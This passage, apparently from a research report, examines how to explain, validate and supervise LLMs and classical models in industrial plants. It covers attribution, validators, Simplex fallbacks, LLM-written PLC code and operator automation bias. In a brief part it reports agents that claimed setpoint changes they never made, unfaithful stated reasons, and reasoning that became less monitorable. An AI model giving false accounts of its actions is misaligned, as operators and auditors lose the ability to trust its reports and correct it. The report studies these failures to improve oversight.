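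Fung and colleagues asked seven practitioners, several of them security engineers, to rate the usefulness of an imperfect ranking of components from 1 to 5. A list of ten components that omitted the right one 40 per cent of the time scored 1.57. The score rose to 2.86 when the omission rate was 20 per cent, and to 4.29 when it was 5 per cent. An unfiltered list of all 34 components scored 2.43, higher than the short list with the most omissions. In the tests, the top ten for the three neural networks omitted the right component 28 to 34 per cent of the time. Seven people's ratings of hypothetical lists are weak evidence, but they suggest that present methods are close to the point where a short list is less useful than an unfiltered one.

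### A stated reason and the actual cause

An LLM can give a reason for its answer in a full sentence, which an anomaly detector can't do. But that reason is also generated output, and it may be plausible without describing what produced the answer. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

An LLM might attribute rising pressure to a fouled condenser "because the cooling-water outlet temperature has risen". The temperature has risen, but the prompt also contains a maintenance ticket that mentions the condenser. Engineers can test whether the ticket affected the diagnosis by repeating the request without it. If the LLM gives the condenser diagnosis in 90 of 100 runs with the ticket and in 30 of 100 without it, the ticket made the difference in about 60 runs. If only 10 explanations mention the ticket, at least about 50 omitted it even though it had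 changed the diagnosis.

This test is a form of attribution and has the same limitations. If the alarm log also points to the condenser, removing either document alone may leave the answer unchanged, which would make both appear irrelevant. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly with the number of documents.

Reasoning that an LLM writes before its answer can affect the answer, because the LLM generates each token partly from the text before it. An explanation written afterwards can't. Even reasoning written beforehand may omit other influences on the answer. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that a reader was less able to tell from it what the model was doing. An owner therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be easier to audit by reading its reasoning.

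An LLM can give a false account of its own actions. Joo and Kim's agents, for example, reported setpoint changes that they never made. A command log can expose such a false report, but it doesn't record why an agent acted, so it can't show whether the reason the agent gives is the actual one.

An LLM's stated reason is false if it cites a reading that was not in the LLM's input. In the answerability audit by Taukoor and colleagues, for example, a model that saw only the command could not truthfully have said that it allowed the command because the light curtain was clear. A conventional program can easily catch such invented evidence by comparing every cited value with the stored prompt, but it can't show that the LLM relied on the genuine readings it cited.

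### Diagnoses that engineers can check

It may not matter much to an engineer whether an LLM's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. If an LLM said that the pressure sensor in the simulated acetone plant reads 1.2 bar too low, an engineer could check the reading against a second gauge without knowing how the LLM reached that diagnosis. An anomaly score of 8.3 gives the engineer no such claim to check. Alhazmi's LLM named the right fault in all 15 of the Tennessee Eastman runs that needed intervention, which suggests that such diagnoses can also be accurate.

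The best argument for using LLMs as an aid to diagnosis is that they can connect several readings, propose a mechanism and predict another reading that would confirm it, whereas an attribution names a component. If the condenser is fouled, for instance, the engineer should find a smaller rise in cooling-water temperature between inlet and outlet. An incorrect prediction would count against the diagnosis, however convincing the LLM's explanation was.

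Checking an LLM's diagnoses does not fully replace knowing why it gave them. Some diagnoses are slow to confirm. For example, a technician can see scale only by opening the jacket. Confirming one diagnosis is also little evidence that the next will be right. If the LLM was right only because the maintenance ticket was right, it may be wrong when the ticket is out of date. To know when to rely on the LLM, an owner needs to know what drives its answers.

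Combining the two kinds of model does not remove the problem. A plant could give a detector's three highest-ranked sensors to an LLM and ask it to explain the alarm using the manuals. The best ranking in the SWaT comparison would, on average, leave almost half of the manipulated components off that list. The LLM could then write a coherent explanation based on the wrong sensors unless it was also given the other readings.

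### What investigators and auditors need

An investigator depends more on records than on explanations. CISA advises owners to log an AI system's inputs, outputs and timestamps, and to record its actions under a separate identity from those of people and other machines. The investigator can then rerun a frozen classical model on the stored readings, changing one reading at a time to see its effect. For an LLM, the records must also include the full prompt, every document it retrieved, and the model version and settings.

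Auditors usually care about patterns across many decisions. If attribution showed that a pump detector relied mainly on the time of day, they might find that all the faults in the training data had happened on night shifts, which no single alarm would have revealed. Auditors can examine an LLM in a similar way by removing the same type of document from many prompts, but an LLM has no fixed list of inputs to test.

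The agencies' advice on explanations suits classical models better than LLMs. CISA suggests that operators request "clear and transparent documentation of decision-making processes" with AI outputs. For a linear model, this can be a table showing how much each input contributed to the output, while an LLM can generate a written explanation that may not reflect how it reached its answer. CISA also recommends interpretable models where possible and describes LLMs, predictive models and deep learning systems as often opaque. It notes that explanation tools are designed to help AI developers and calls it an "open question" whether they would be adequate for OT.

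### A trial with engineers

Answering that question requires an experiment that measures how people use explanations. Engineers and operators could diagnose faults on a plant simulator, where the researchers know the true cause of each fault and can mix in false alarms. Each participant would work under four conditions: the alarm alone, the alarm with a ranked list of ten sensors, the alarm with an LLM's diagnosis, and the alarm with that diagnosis plus links to the readings it cites. The researchers would deliberately make some of the rankings and diagnoses wrong.

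The researchers would measure how often and how quickly participants found the faulty part, how often they dismissed a false alarm, and how often they accepted a wrong explanation. If 60 per cent of diagnoses were right with the alarm alone, about 150 diagnoses per condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement to 75 per cent. Thirty participants diagnosing 20 faults each would provide that number, but the trial would need somewhat more because results from the same person are not independent.

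An explanation tool would be adequate for repairs if participants found faults more often or faster with it and rarely followed its wrong explanations. If they were equally confident in right and wrong explanations, the tool would increase trust without improving judgement. A second group could try to reconstruct the model's decision using only the logs of a finished incident. The researchers would then test each reconstruction by changing the input the group identified as decisive and rerunning the model.

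## Whether checking each output makes up for an unverified model

Engineers can check a model's outputs even when they cannot prove what the model will do or find out why it did something. In a running plant, a validator can test each proposed action before it takes effect. If an LLM has written a control program, engineers can check the program before loading it. Both checks protect the plant only against errors they can detect, and neither improves the model.

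### An LLM supervising a simulated plant

Alhazmi tested a validator on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. The plant's interlock stops production if the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa or 175°C, or if any of three vessels gets too full or too empty. Basic controllers hold pressures, temperatures and levels at their setpoints. A stronger reference controller, based on a strategy engineers designed for this plant, adds composition trims, which correct the mix of reactants, and overrides, which cut production as a limit approaches.

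The LLM worked above the basic controllers. The software called it every two hours and when an alarm sounded, up to 12 times in a run. Each call supplied the alarms, the trends and the estimated time to each limit. The LLM could then change one of nine setpoints, switch on the trims or the overrides, start one of four prepared procedures, do nothing or shut the plant down. It could try an action on a simulator before proposing it.

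Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise, for up to 48 simulated hours. The basic controllers can handle five of the scenarios without help. In another five, they let the reactor pressure rise until the interlock trips the plant. The other three require a larger change in product composition than the basic controllers can manage. A run failed if the plant tripped or the LLM shut it down.

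| Configuration | Runs within limits | Proposals that fixed limits rejected | Runs in which it named the right cause at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controllers | 24 of 39 | – | – |
| Reference controller | 39 of 39 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 of 39 | 3 | 33 of 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 | 10 | 32 of 39 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 27 | 30 of 39 |
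| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 13 | 29 of 39 |

All four LLM configurations clearly did better than the basic controllers. The sample is too small to show whether they differ from one another or from the reference controller, and 39 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of several per cent. The main configuration, Sonnet 5 at high effort, was also more cautious than the reference controller. In the 15 runs that would otherwise have tripped, it fed in about 19 per cent less of one reactant, which reduces production.

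### How much the LLM added

Alhazmi also tested a scripted rule table with the same information, actions and validator as the LLM. The table cut production when the pressure became critical, switched on the protective components when alarms persisted, and adjusted the relevant setpoint when a level alarm sounded. It kept the plant within limits as well as the LLM did, so a few fixed rules were enough to use the prepared components well.

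The LLM named the correct cause in all 15 dangerous runs, and the rule table did so in 2. The rule table's low score is unsurprising, because it reacts to alarm limits and was not designed to diagnose causes. The LLM's score is also generous, because it chose from a list of 12 causes and got credit if any of its answers during a run was right. Its last answer was right less often.

Correct diagnosis mattered less to the outcome than one might expect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the right cause in the fewest runs but never tripped the plant, perhaps because switching on the right component can help even when the stated reason is wrong.

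### A trip in which every action was valid

In the hardest scenario, the mix of reactants changed while the plant was running at raised production. Sonnet 5 at low effort misdiagnosed the problem as a sticking valve, switched on the overrides and repeatedly corrected setpoints. The validator accepted all of these actions, but the liquid level in the stripper, one of the three vessels, kept rising until the interlock stopped the plant after 11.6 hours. At high effort, with the same noise, the model identified the reactant problem, switched on the trims and cut production in stages, which kept the plant running. One pair of runs is too few to measure the effect of reasoning effort.

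The validator does not check diagnoses, and its forward simulation could not expose the error in this diagnosis because its plant model does not include the actual disturbance. The LLM tests its proposals on the same simulator, so an error in the simulator can affect both the proposal and the check, much as a faulty sensor can affect both a controller and a safety system.

GLM-5.2 caused the other two trips. In one, it mistook a fluctuation for a compound fault and drained the stripper by intervening, when the basic controllers would have corrected the fluctuation. In the other, it first identified the problem correctly, then switched to a false diagnosis of lost feed and overfilled the stripper. The four configurations intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that required no intervention, although this caused a trip in only one of them.

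A validator also cannot catch a model's failure to act, because it checks only the actions the model proposes. In one scenario, the operator's target for a component of the product fell from 54 to 40 per cent. Sonnet 5 took no action in any of the three runs, and the product settled 13.6 percentage points from its target. When Alhazmi added the gap between target and product to the information the LLM received, the model acted every time and the error shrank to 0.2 points.

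### The same runs without the validator

Alhazmi repeated the 39 runs of the main configuration without the forward simulation, and then without any checks, to find out how much the validator had contributed. The plant stayed within limits in all 39 runs both times. With the full validator, the simulation never rejected anything, and the fixed limits rejected three proposals at or just beyond a limit. Without the validator, those three proposals took effect and did no harm.

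Alhazmi reasonably concludes that the good decisions were the model's own. But the test did not measure the validator's value, because the model proposed nothing dangerous for it to stop. Alhazmi removed the checks only from the configuration with the fewest rejections, not from GLM-5.2, which had 27. The model was also still limited to a short list of possible actions, which is itself a strong check.

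An earlier study, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, found that feedback from a validator mattered more. In its first test, LLMs had to find a route from a fault back to normal operation in 180 random diagrams of plant states and permitted transitions, with 4 to 25 states each. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time within five corrections. In the second test, an LLM set the power of two laboratory heaters and held the average temperature about as well as a conventional PID controller. The researchers found that repeated checking and correction was critical to handling the heaters' nonlinear behaviour.

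The two studies' results probably differ because of both the models and the tasks. GPT-4o is much older than Sonnet 5, and choosing a heater's power leaves more room for small errors than choosing a prepared component. Conventional methods were strong alternatives in both studies. An ordinary search algorithm is certain to find a valid route through 25 states if one exists, and the rule table prevented the same trips as Sonnet 5. Neither study shows a checked LLM handling a fault for which engineers had prepared no remedy.

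### Judging the action separately from the diagnosis

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing industrial LLMs by scoring the diagnosis and the proposed action separately. An LLM may correctly recognise that a reactor has lost cooling and still recommend an action that relies on a suspect flow reading or exceeds the LLM's authority. It may also fail to identify the fault but sensibly ask for a check or hand the decision to someone else. ADMITBench accepts such answers when the situation calls for them. One of its distillation cases requires the LLM to escalate because it has no authority to act.

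Each proposal has to pass five gates. The record must be complete, the evidence valid, the relevant hazard understood, the action within authority and procedure, and the predicted physical consequences acceptable. A proposal that fails any gate gets no score. This matters because a weighted average could hide a serious defect. With ADMITBench's own weights, a proposal that scored zero for permissibility and full marks for everything else would average

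0.15 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.80.

A ranking by average might put it above a permitted but less efficient action.

ADMITBench is an offline test, so the people who write each case know the true fault and can fail an LLM that blames a valve for a problem with the reactants. A validator in a running plant can't make that check because the true fault isn't known in advance. ADMITBench's verdicts still depend on the quality of the plant description, and Misra and colleagues warn that an incomplete procedure or a wrong safety limit can make a verdict misleading. The first release covers a stirred reactor and a distillation column, both described by the same project, and includes no results for any model. A version for the Tennessee Eastman plant is only planned.

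### A proven controller in reserve

Engineers can put a similar check around a classical model. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the process while a simple monitor tracks the plant. If the plant comes too close to a limit, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe. Misra and colleagues also describe Black-Box Simplex, which extends the idea to controllers whose inner workings are unavailable.

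Suppose a neural network controls the vessel's steam valve and the pressure must stay below 10 bar. The fallback controller shuts off the steam and starts the cooling. Engineers have proved that the pressure then rises by at most another 0.6 bar before it falls. The monitor checks the pressure every ten seconds, and even with the steam valve fully open the pressure can't rise by more than 0.2 bar in that time. The monitor must therefore switch as soon as the pressure exceeds

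10 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 9.2 bar.

If the pressure is just under 9.2 bar at one check, it can be at most 9.4 bar at the next. The monitor then switches, and the pressure peaks below 10 bar. This calculation doesn't depend on the neural network's internal workings, so the same protection would apply if an LLM replaced it. However, the plant can't operate normally between 9.2 and 10 bar, where it may be most productive. The guarantee also covers only the pressure limit, so a network that held the liquid 2 degrees too cold would never trigger the switch.

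Simplex works only if a safe fallback exists. An LLM that manages abnormal situations may not have one, unlike a learned controller in normal operation. When Alhazmi's validator rejects a proposal, the basic controllers stay in charge, and in 15 of the 39 runs the plant was heading for a trip under them. The validator therefore compares each action with doing nothing. If the simulation predicts that the plant will trip in three hours anyway, the validator may accept an action that brings the trip forward by up to six minutes. Such a check can help save production, but the plant's safety depends on the independent interlock.

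The monitor or validator also needs current readings. Du and Chan point out that an LLM bases its decision on data collected before it started to compute. If a light curtain was clear when the LLM received the request but somebody has since reached into the machine, a check against the old data will approve the wrong action. Taukoor and colleagues mention an LLM interface that changes settings on a spray-coating machine with no safety check between the model and the controller, although the interface's developers note that one could be added.

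### PLC programs that an LLM writes

Checking is easier when the LLM finishes its work before the plant depends on it. An LLM can draft a program in Structured Text, a PLC programming language. A compiler then checks that the program is well formed, and engineers use a model checker to try to prove that it has certain properties before testing it. The PLC runs a conventional program, so the LLM's random choices and slow answers no longer matter during operation.

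A model checker considers every sequence of inputs that the program could receive. Many of these tools are bounded, so they examine only a fixed number of the PLC's cycles, or scans. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) removes this limit with k-induction. The tool tries to prove that a property holds for the first k scans, and that whenever it holds for k scans in a row, it also holds for the next one. If both proofs succeed, the property holds however long the program runs. According to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), the particle-physics laboratory CERN has used its own PLC model checker, PLCverif, in production since 2019.

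LLM4PLC, an early system of this kind from 2024, passed the LLM's code through a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker and returned the errors for correction. This raised the share of programs that passed from 47 to 72 per cent, according to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). LLM4PLC's successor, Agents4PLC, used several LLM agents. With GPT-4o, it produced verifiable programs for 68 per cent of easy tasks and 42.3 per cent of medium ones, according to *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026). *AutoPLC* (2024) reached 78 per cent on the same 23 tasks.

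These rates depend heavily on the tasks and on what counts as success. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, tested four systems on 117 tasks with seven newer LLMs. Their own system passed 72.6 per cent on average, Agents4PLC 63.9 per cent, AutoPLC 62.4 per cent and LLM4PLC 30.2 per cent. A program passed if the model checker could prove at least 80 per cent of its properties. This threshold is reasonable for comparing systems but a poor criterion for a plant, because a program with ten properties could break two of them, including an interlock, and still pass.

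The proofs also had gaps, because the model checker reached no conclusion on any of the 174 properties of programs with timers. Many interlocks need a timer, such as one that stops a pump after two seconds of low suction pressure. KUKA, a maker of industrial robots, now uses SemaPLC in its development software. Tu and colleagues, some of whom work at KUKA, cite reports from internal projects of 45 per cent less development time, but this figure does not measure how many faults remained.

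### A correct proof with the steam still on

Even a complete proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. Suppose an LLM drafts this program for the vessel's steam valve:

```
IF Start AND LidClosed THEN Steam := TRUE;  END_IF;
IF Stop                THEN Steam := FALSE; END_IF;
```

The engineers ask the model checker to prove that the steam never switches on while the lid is open. The proof succeeds, because only the first line switches the steam on and it requires a closed lid. Then somebody opens the lid during heating:

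| Scan | Start pressed | Lid | Steam | "Steam never switches on with the lid open" | "Steam is never on with the lid open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Closed | On | True | True |
| 2 | No | Closed | On | True | True |
| 3 | No | Open | On | True | False |

The program meets its specification but is unsafe. A third line that switches the steam off whenever the lid is open would fix it, but the model checker checks only the properties that the engineers specify. Even a property requiring the steam to be off whenever the lid is open would cover only the command to the valve. If the valve sticks open, or the lid switch wrongly reports "closed", steam can still flow.

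Specifications often contain mistakes. When PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks for Tu and colleagues, they found defects in the tests for 43, and the researchers eventually revised 53. The risk is greater when the LLM writes both the program and its specification. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that was supposed to hand a workpiece to a receiver. The program and the properties written to check it both required the receiver to confirm delivery before the gripper let go, but in the simulated plant the receiver could confirm delivery only after the gripper let go. The program therefore passed its checks but could never finish the task.

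### Errors between scans and in the machine

Tests can find errors that a specification does not cover, if they check the output at the right moment. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, compared LLM-written programs with correct ones after every scan, on 301 tasks. Across eight LLMs and four ways of using them, 84 per cent of the programs compiled but only 72 per cent behaved correctly throughout. In one faulty program, a light came on one scan late because the program ran its timer before passing it the motion sensor's new reading. Of 157 such faulty programs, checking only the final scan missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34. A delay of one scan is harmless in a light but may matter if two valves must never be open together.

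The best method in this study had the LLM write five programs, repair those that did not compile and choose one by running tests it had written beforehand. This raised the success rate from 75 to 83 per cent. However, the tests were unreliable. In a small follow-up, only 75 of 138 sets accepted every output of a correct program.

Chen and colleagues also rebuilt SemaPLC with GPT-4o. Its final check accepted 75 programs, six of which were wrong, and rejected 42 correct ones. The 8 per cent error rate among accepted programs is far too high to use them for an interlock without further review, although newer LLMs would probably do better.

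PLCWorld also simulates the machine that the program controls. In one of its examples, a program commands a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow but still within its specification, the lift rises without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, but the program never checks that the gripper is holding the workpiece.

GPT-5.5 completed 84 per cent of easy cases in the PLCWorld test but only 24.5 per cent of hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. It broke a safety rule in 65 per cent of its runs on hard tasks that involved moving machinery into position. Four systems that add checking to the LLM, including SemaPLC and AutoPLC, did not consistently improve the results. Kim and colleagues adapted these systems for the test, so the originals might do better. The simulator leaves out contact forces, so a real gripper could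 fail in ways the test does not capture.

These results support using LLMs to draft PLC code more than they support letting the LLM's own checks approve it. A faulty draft does no harm until somebody loads it onto the PLC, and engineers can take as long as they need to review the specification, add missing properties and test the program on the real machine. An operator responding to rising pressure does not have time to examine a validator.

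### A trial on a real plant

A trial of checks during operation would have to measure how many harmful proposals a validator stops. It could use a pilot plant with an independent safety system, where a trip costs little. Researchers would create real faults, such as a sensor that reads too low, a stuck valve or a blocked cooler, and some of the faults should have no prepared remedy. They would test each fault with operators alone, with a rule table and the validator, and with an LLM and the validator. If 20 per cent of faults ended in a trip with the rule table, testing about 200 faults under each arrangement would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reduction to 10 per cent.

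A good LLM would make too few harmful proposals to test the validator, as happened with Alhazmi's main configuration. The researchers would therefore also give the validator harmful proposals from engineers and weaker LLMs, mixed with sound ones. If it stopped all 299 of a varied set of harmful proposals, they could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of that kind. They need the sound proposals because a validator that rejected everything would also stop all 299.

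Many of the harmful proposals will probably be permitted actions based on a wrong diagnosis, since such actions caused all three trips in Alhazmi's experiment. If the validator let most of them through, the owner could use the LLM only for actions that the plant can tolerate when the diagnosis is wrong. If the rule table did as well as the LLM even on faults without a prepared remedy, the owner would have no reason to give the LLM control.

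## Whether a human who approves each action prevents the errors

An operator can sometimes recognize that a permitted action is based on a wrong diagnosis, which a validator cannot do. The suppliers' table requires an operator, called a command broker, to approve each action when a generative model is used on more critical equipment. This requirement depends on the operator's ability to catch such errors.

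Human approval would be a strong safeguard if operators judged the plant as well after reading an LLM's advice as before, but experiments on people who work with AI advice give good reason to doubt that they do. Suppose 5 per cent of the LLM's proposals are wrong. If operators' judgement were unaffected and they missed one wrong proposal in ten, the failure rate that HSE assumes for a response to an alarm, only 0.5 per cent of all proposals would be both wrong and approved.

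### What a command broker needs

To catch an error, an operator needs time to check the proposal, information that does not come from the model, the skill to recognise a bad action, the authority to refuse it, and a workable alternative. The two kinds of model make different demands on each:

| The operator needs | Alarm or number from a classical model | Recommendation from a generative model |
|---|---|---|
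| Time | Arrives almost at once and takes seconds to read | May take many seconds to arrive, and contains several claims |
| Independent information | One value to compare with another instrument | Each claim needs its own check, and the text already quotes readings, so the operator may not look at the instruments |
| Skill | The operator has to work out the cause and remedy | The operator has to find the flaw in a finished argument |
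| Authority to refuse | Ignoring an alarm is easy, perhaps too easy | The operator may have to justify overruling a reasoned recommendation |
| Workable alternative | The usual procedure | The usual procedure, but with less time left to start it |

Authority is easy to overlook. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned for permission to stop the AI could already have switched it off.

Approval also fails if the model can send commands to the equipment without it. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a SANS Institute survey on AI threats to industrial plants, in which 26 per cent of AI deployments used in operations could write data or commands to control systems. Respondents were unsure whether another 26 per cent could, so operators of those systems might not know that there are commands to approve.

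### Automation bias

People tend to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls automation bias. This leads them to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system did not flag. The opposite error is disuse, or ignoring a system that is right, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. Disuse is probably the greater risk for an operator who gets 14 false alarms a day from a pump detector, while an operator who reads well-argued advice from an LLM is probably more at risk of following it when it is wrong.

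*Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

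If operators behaved like the very experienced radiologists, they would approve about 55 per cent of the LLM's bad proposals instead of 10 per cent. Approval would then reduce the LLM's error rate from 5 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. With inexperienced staff, the rate would fall only to about 4 per cent. These figures are a warning rather than an estimate, because reading mammograms differs from operating a control panel and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a high rate.

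The suggestions in that experiment were single categories of the kind a classical model returns, so automation bias can occur without fluent text. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an even simpler task, in which participants judged whether an image contained more dark or light cells. On images the AI got wrong, participants who saw its answers made errors in 32 to 35 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for people without AI. A warning that the AI could err made little difference at first (32 against 35 per cent) and more in a later phase (15 against 24 per cent).

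Fluent text may still make the bias worse, because confident language can suggest more certainty than the model's output deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no direct test of it in the studies it reviewed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points to one reason the effect is hard to measure: an LLM's answer can be partly correct. For example, an operator may confirm that the pressure is rising, as the LLM wrote, and then accept a wrong explanation for it.

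Explaining the advice does not reliably help the human catch errors. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Linking each claim to a live reading could make checking that easy, though a paragraph of argument probably would not.

### Experiments with simulated control rooms

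The closest evidence from the process industry comes from a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the performance of 87 volunteers, mostly chemical-engineering students, who each had to handle three faults. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritised alarms, and the third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same tools as the third, plus an AI system that detected the fault early, described its possible consequences and listed the steps to recover.

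The table compares the 21 people who had the AI with the 21 who had the same alarms and procedures but no AI. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect.

| Fault | Speed with AI | Error rate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails in the methanol tank | Faster reaction and recovery (p < 0.001) | No detectable change (p = 1) |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Faster reaction and recovery (p < 0.001) | No detectable change (p = 1) |
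| Reactor cooling fails, with a flood of alarms | No significant change in reaction time (p = 0.15) | No significant change (p = 0.18) |

The AI therefore helped most with the two simpler faults and showed little benefit in the alarm flood, when operators most need help. The groups were too small to rule out a useful effect on errors: with 21 people in each, the chance of detecting even a fall from 50 to 10 per cent was only about 80 per cent. The only significant fall in the error rate came with alarm prioritisation during the alarm flood (p = 0.034). This was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups concerned, so it may be due to chance.

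*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support in Control Rooms* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulator with 47 participants. Those with AI support again responded faster, but the plant ended in about the same condition in both groups. Eye tracking showed that the AI group looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the procedures. According to the abstract, the AI increased situational awareness, but according to the detailed results, awareness was lower in the AI group.

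Neither experiment included a condition with wrong advice, and Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as ideal. The results therefore show that people can act faster on good advice, but not how often they would stop a bad action. Both experiments also used classical systems, built on probabilistic models and, in the 2024 study, reinforcement learning. Similar control-room experiments with a generative adviser are hard to find, so the claim that a command broker catches an LLM's errors lacks a direct test.

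### Ninety seconds or thirty days

Suppose a fault will drive the pressure in the steam-heated vessel to its trip limit in 90 seconds. An LLM needs 30 seconds to answer, and the operator needs 20 to read the recommendation and 40 to check it against other gauges. Of the other two columns, one shows a classical model that returns only a valve position, and the other shows a maintenance recommendation. All the times are invented except the 30 days' warning, which is the goal in a fictional generator project that CISA uses as an example.

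| | LLM, rising pressure | Classical model, rising pressure | LLM, generator maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the limit or failure | 90 seconds | 90 seconds | 30 days |
| Model's answer | 30 seconds | 1 second | 30 seconds |
| Reading | 20 seconds | 4 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Checking | 40 seconds | 40 seconds | 2 days |
| Left for action | None | 45 seconds | About 28 days |

In the first column, a careful operator approves the action just as the plant trips. Skipping the check leaves 40 seconds, but approval then adds delay and almost no protection. The classical model leaves some time, but the vessel also needs time to respond. If the pressure takes 30 seconds to reverse after the valve moves, the operator has 15 seconds to spare. Interlocks and the safety system should handle faults this fast, whichever model gives the advice.

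Time pressure can also make the approvals worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated a percentage in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The rate is higher when only the assessments in which the AI was wrong are counted, because the 560 include those in which it was right. Time pressure did not change how often the experts made this mistake, but it made their errors larger.

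Approval can work well for the generator because a technician has weeks to measure the vibration, listen to the bearings and ask a colleague. A wrong recommendation to replace a part mostly wastes money. A wrong "no action needed" is more dangerous because the technician has nothing to approve, so the plant still needs its ordinary inspections.

### Skill and the return to manual control

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the others to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases. The operator also gets less practice, because the automation does the routine work. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) adds that people are poor at monitoring.

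The two kinds of model probably weaken different skills. Operators at Yokkaichi once made about 96 valve adjustments a day, but one hired since the learned controller took over may never have made any outside training. An LLM adviser leaves the valves to people but takes over some of the diagnosis, and a command broker needs that skill to recognise a wrong diagnosis. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* cites a study in which students who practised with generative AI did 17 per cent worse in exams without it than students who had never used it. Students are still learning, whereas experienced operators already have their skills, so the loss in a control room could be smaller or slower. CISA warns of the same loss of skill and recommends keeping up manual skills alongside AI.

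An operator who refuses a model's action may also have to run the process without it. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that only 15 per cent of the 696 practitioners in SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) said their critical processes could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours. Another 34 per cent said they were partially capable, and 40 per cent did not know. Frontline engineers and operators, who would have to run the process manually, were required participants in only 58 per cent of the exercises that security leaders described.

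This question concerned the loss of the plant's central control system, for example after a cyberattack. Losing an LLM adviser is much less serious, because the conventional controllers keep running. The figure applies more closely to a plant that has replaced those controllers with a learned model and kept no conventional fallback. It is also based on self-assessment, so a test might show that some of the 15 per cent are wrong. SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026).

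### Better ways to ask for approval

Supporters of human approval can argue that these experiments underrate real operators. An operator may know that a contractor is working on the standby pump today or that one gauge always sticks in cold weather, and no model has that information unless somebody records it. Operators also have a stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies with strong effects used online participants with no knowledge of the task.

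This is a fair objection to the results from students and laypeople, but not to those from the radiologists, who were experts reading mammograms. The timing of the advice may matter more. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured the accuracy of radiography professionals and students before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, far less than in the mammogram experiment. The studies differ in other ways too, but *Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it.

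A control room could ask the operator to enter a suspected cause before the LLM's diagnosis appears. The screen could then show readings from instruments that the LLM did not use. A second approver may help less than expected. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* describes a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as single decision-makers, and people who had learned about the bias and been encouraged to verify did better.

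All of these checks take time and effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra work. If an LLM proposes 50 changes in a shift and each check takes four minutes, checking takes 200 minutes. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report on AI threats, recommends automatically limiting the size and speed of changes and requiring a person to sign off on those related to safety. This would leave the operator with fewer decisions and more time for each.

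### An experiment on the form of the advice

An experiment could test whether approval works better for one kind of model by giving operators the same advice in two forms. Licensed or qualified operators would handle faults on a plant simulator. In half the cases, they would see a proposed setpoint and an alarm, and in the other half, an LLM's written argument for the same setpoint. Both forms would appear after the same delay, and the same small share of proposals would be wrong in each. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) used a similar method for everyday tasks, planting plausible errors in an LLM's answers and measuring how much they affected people's final work.

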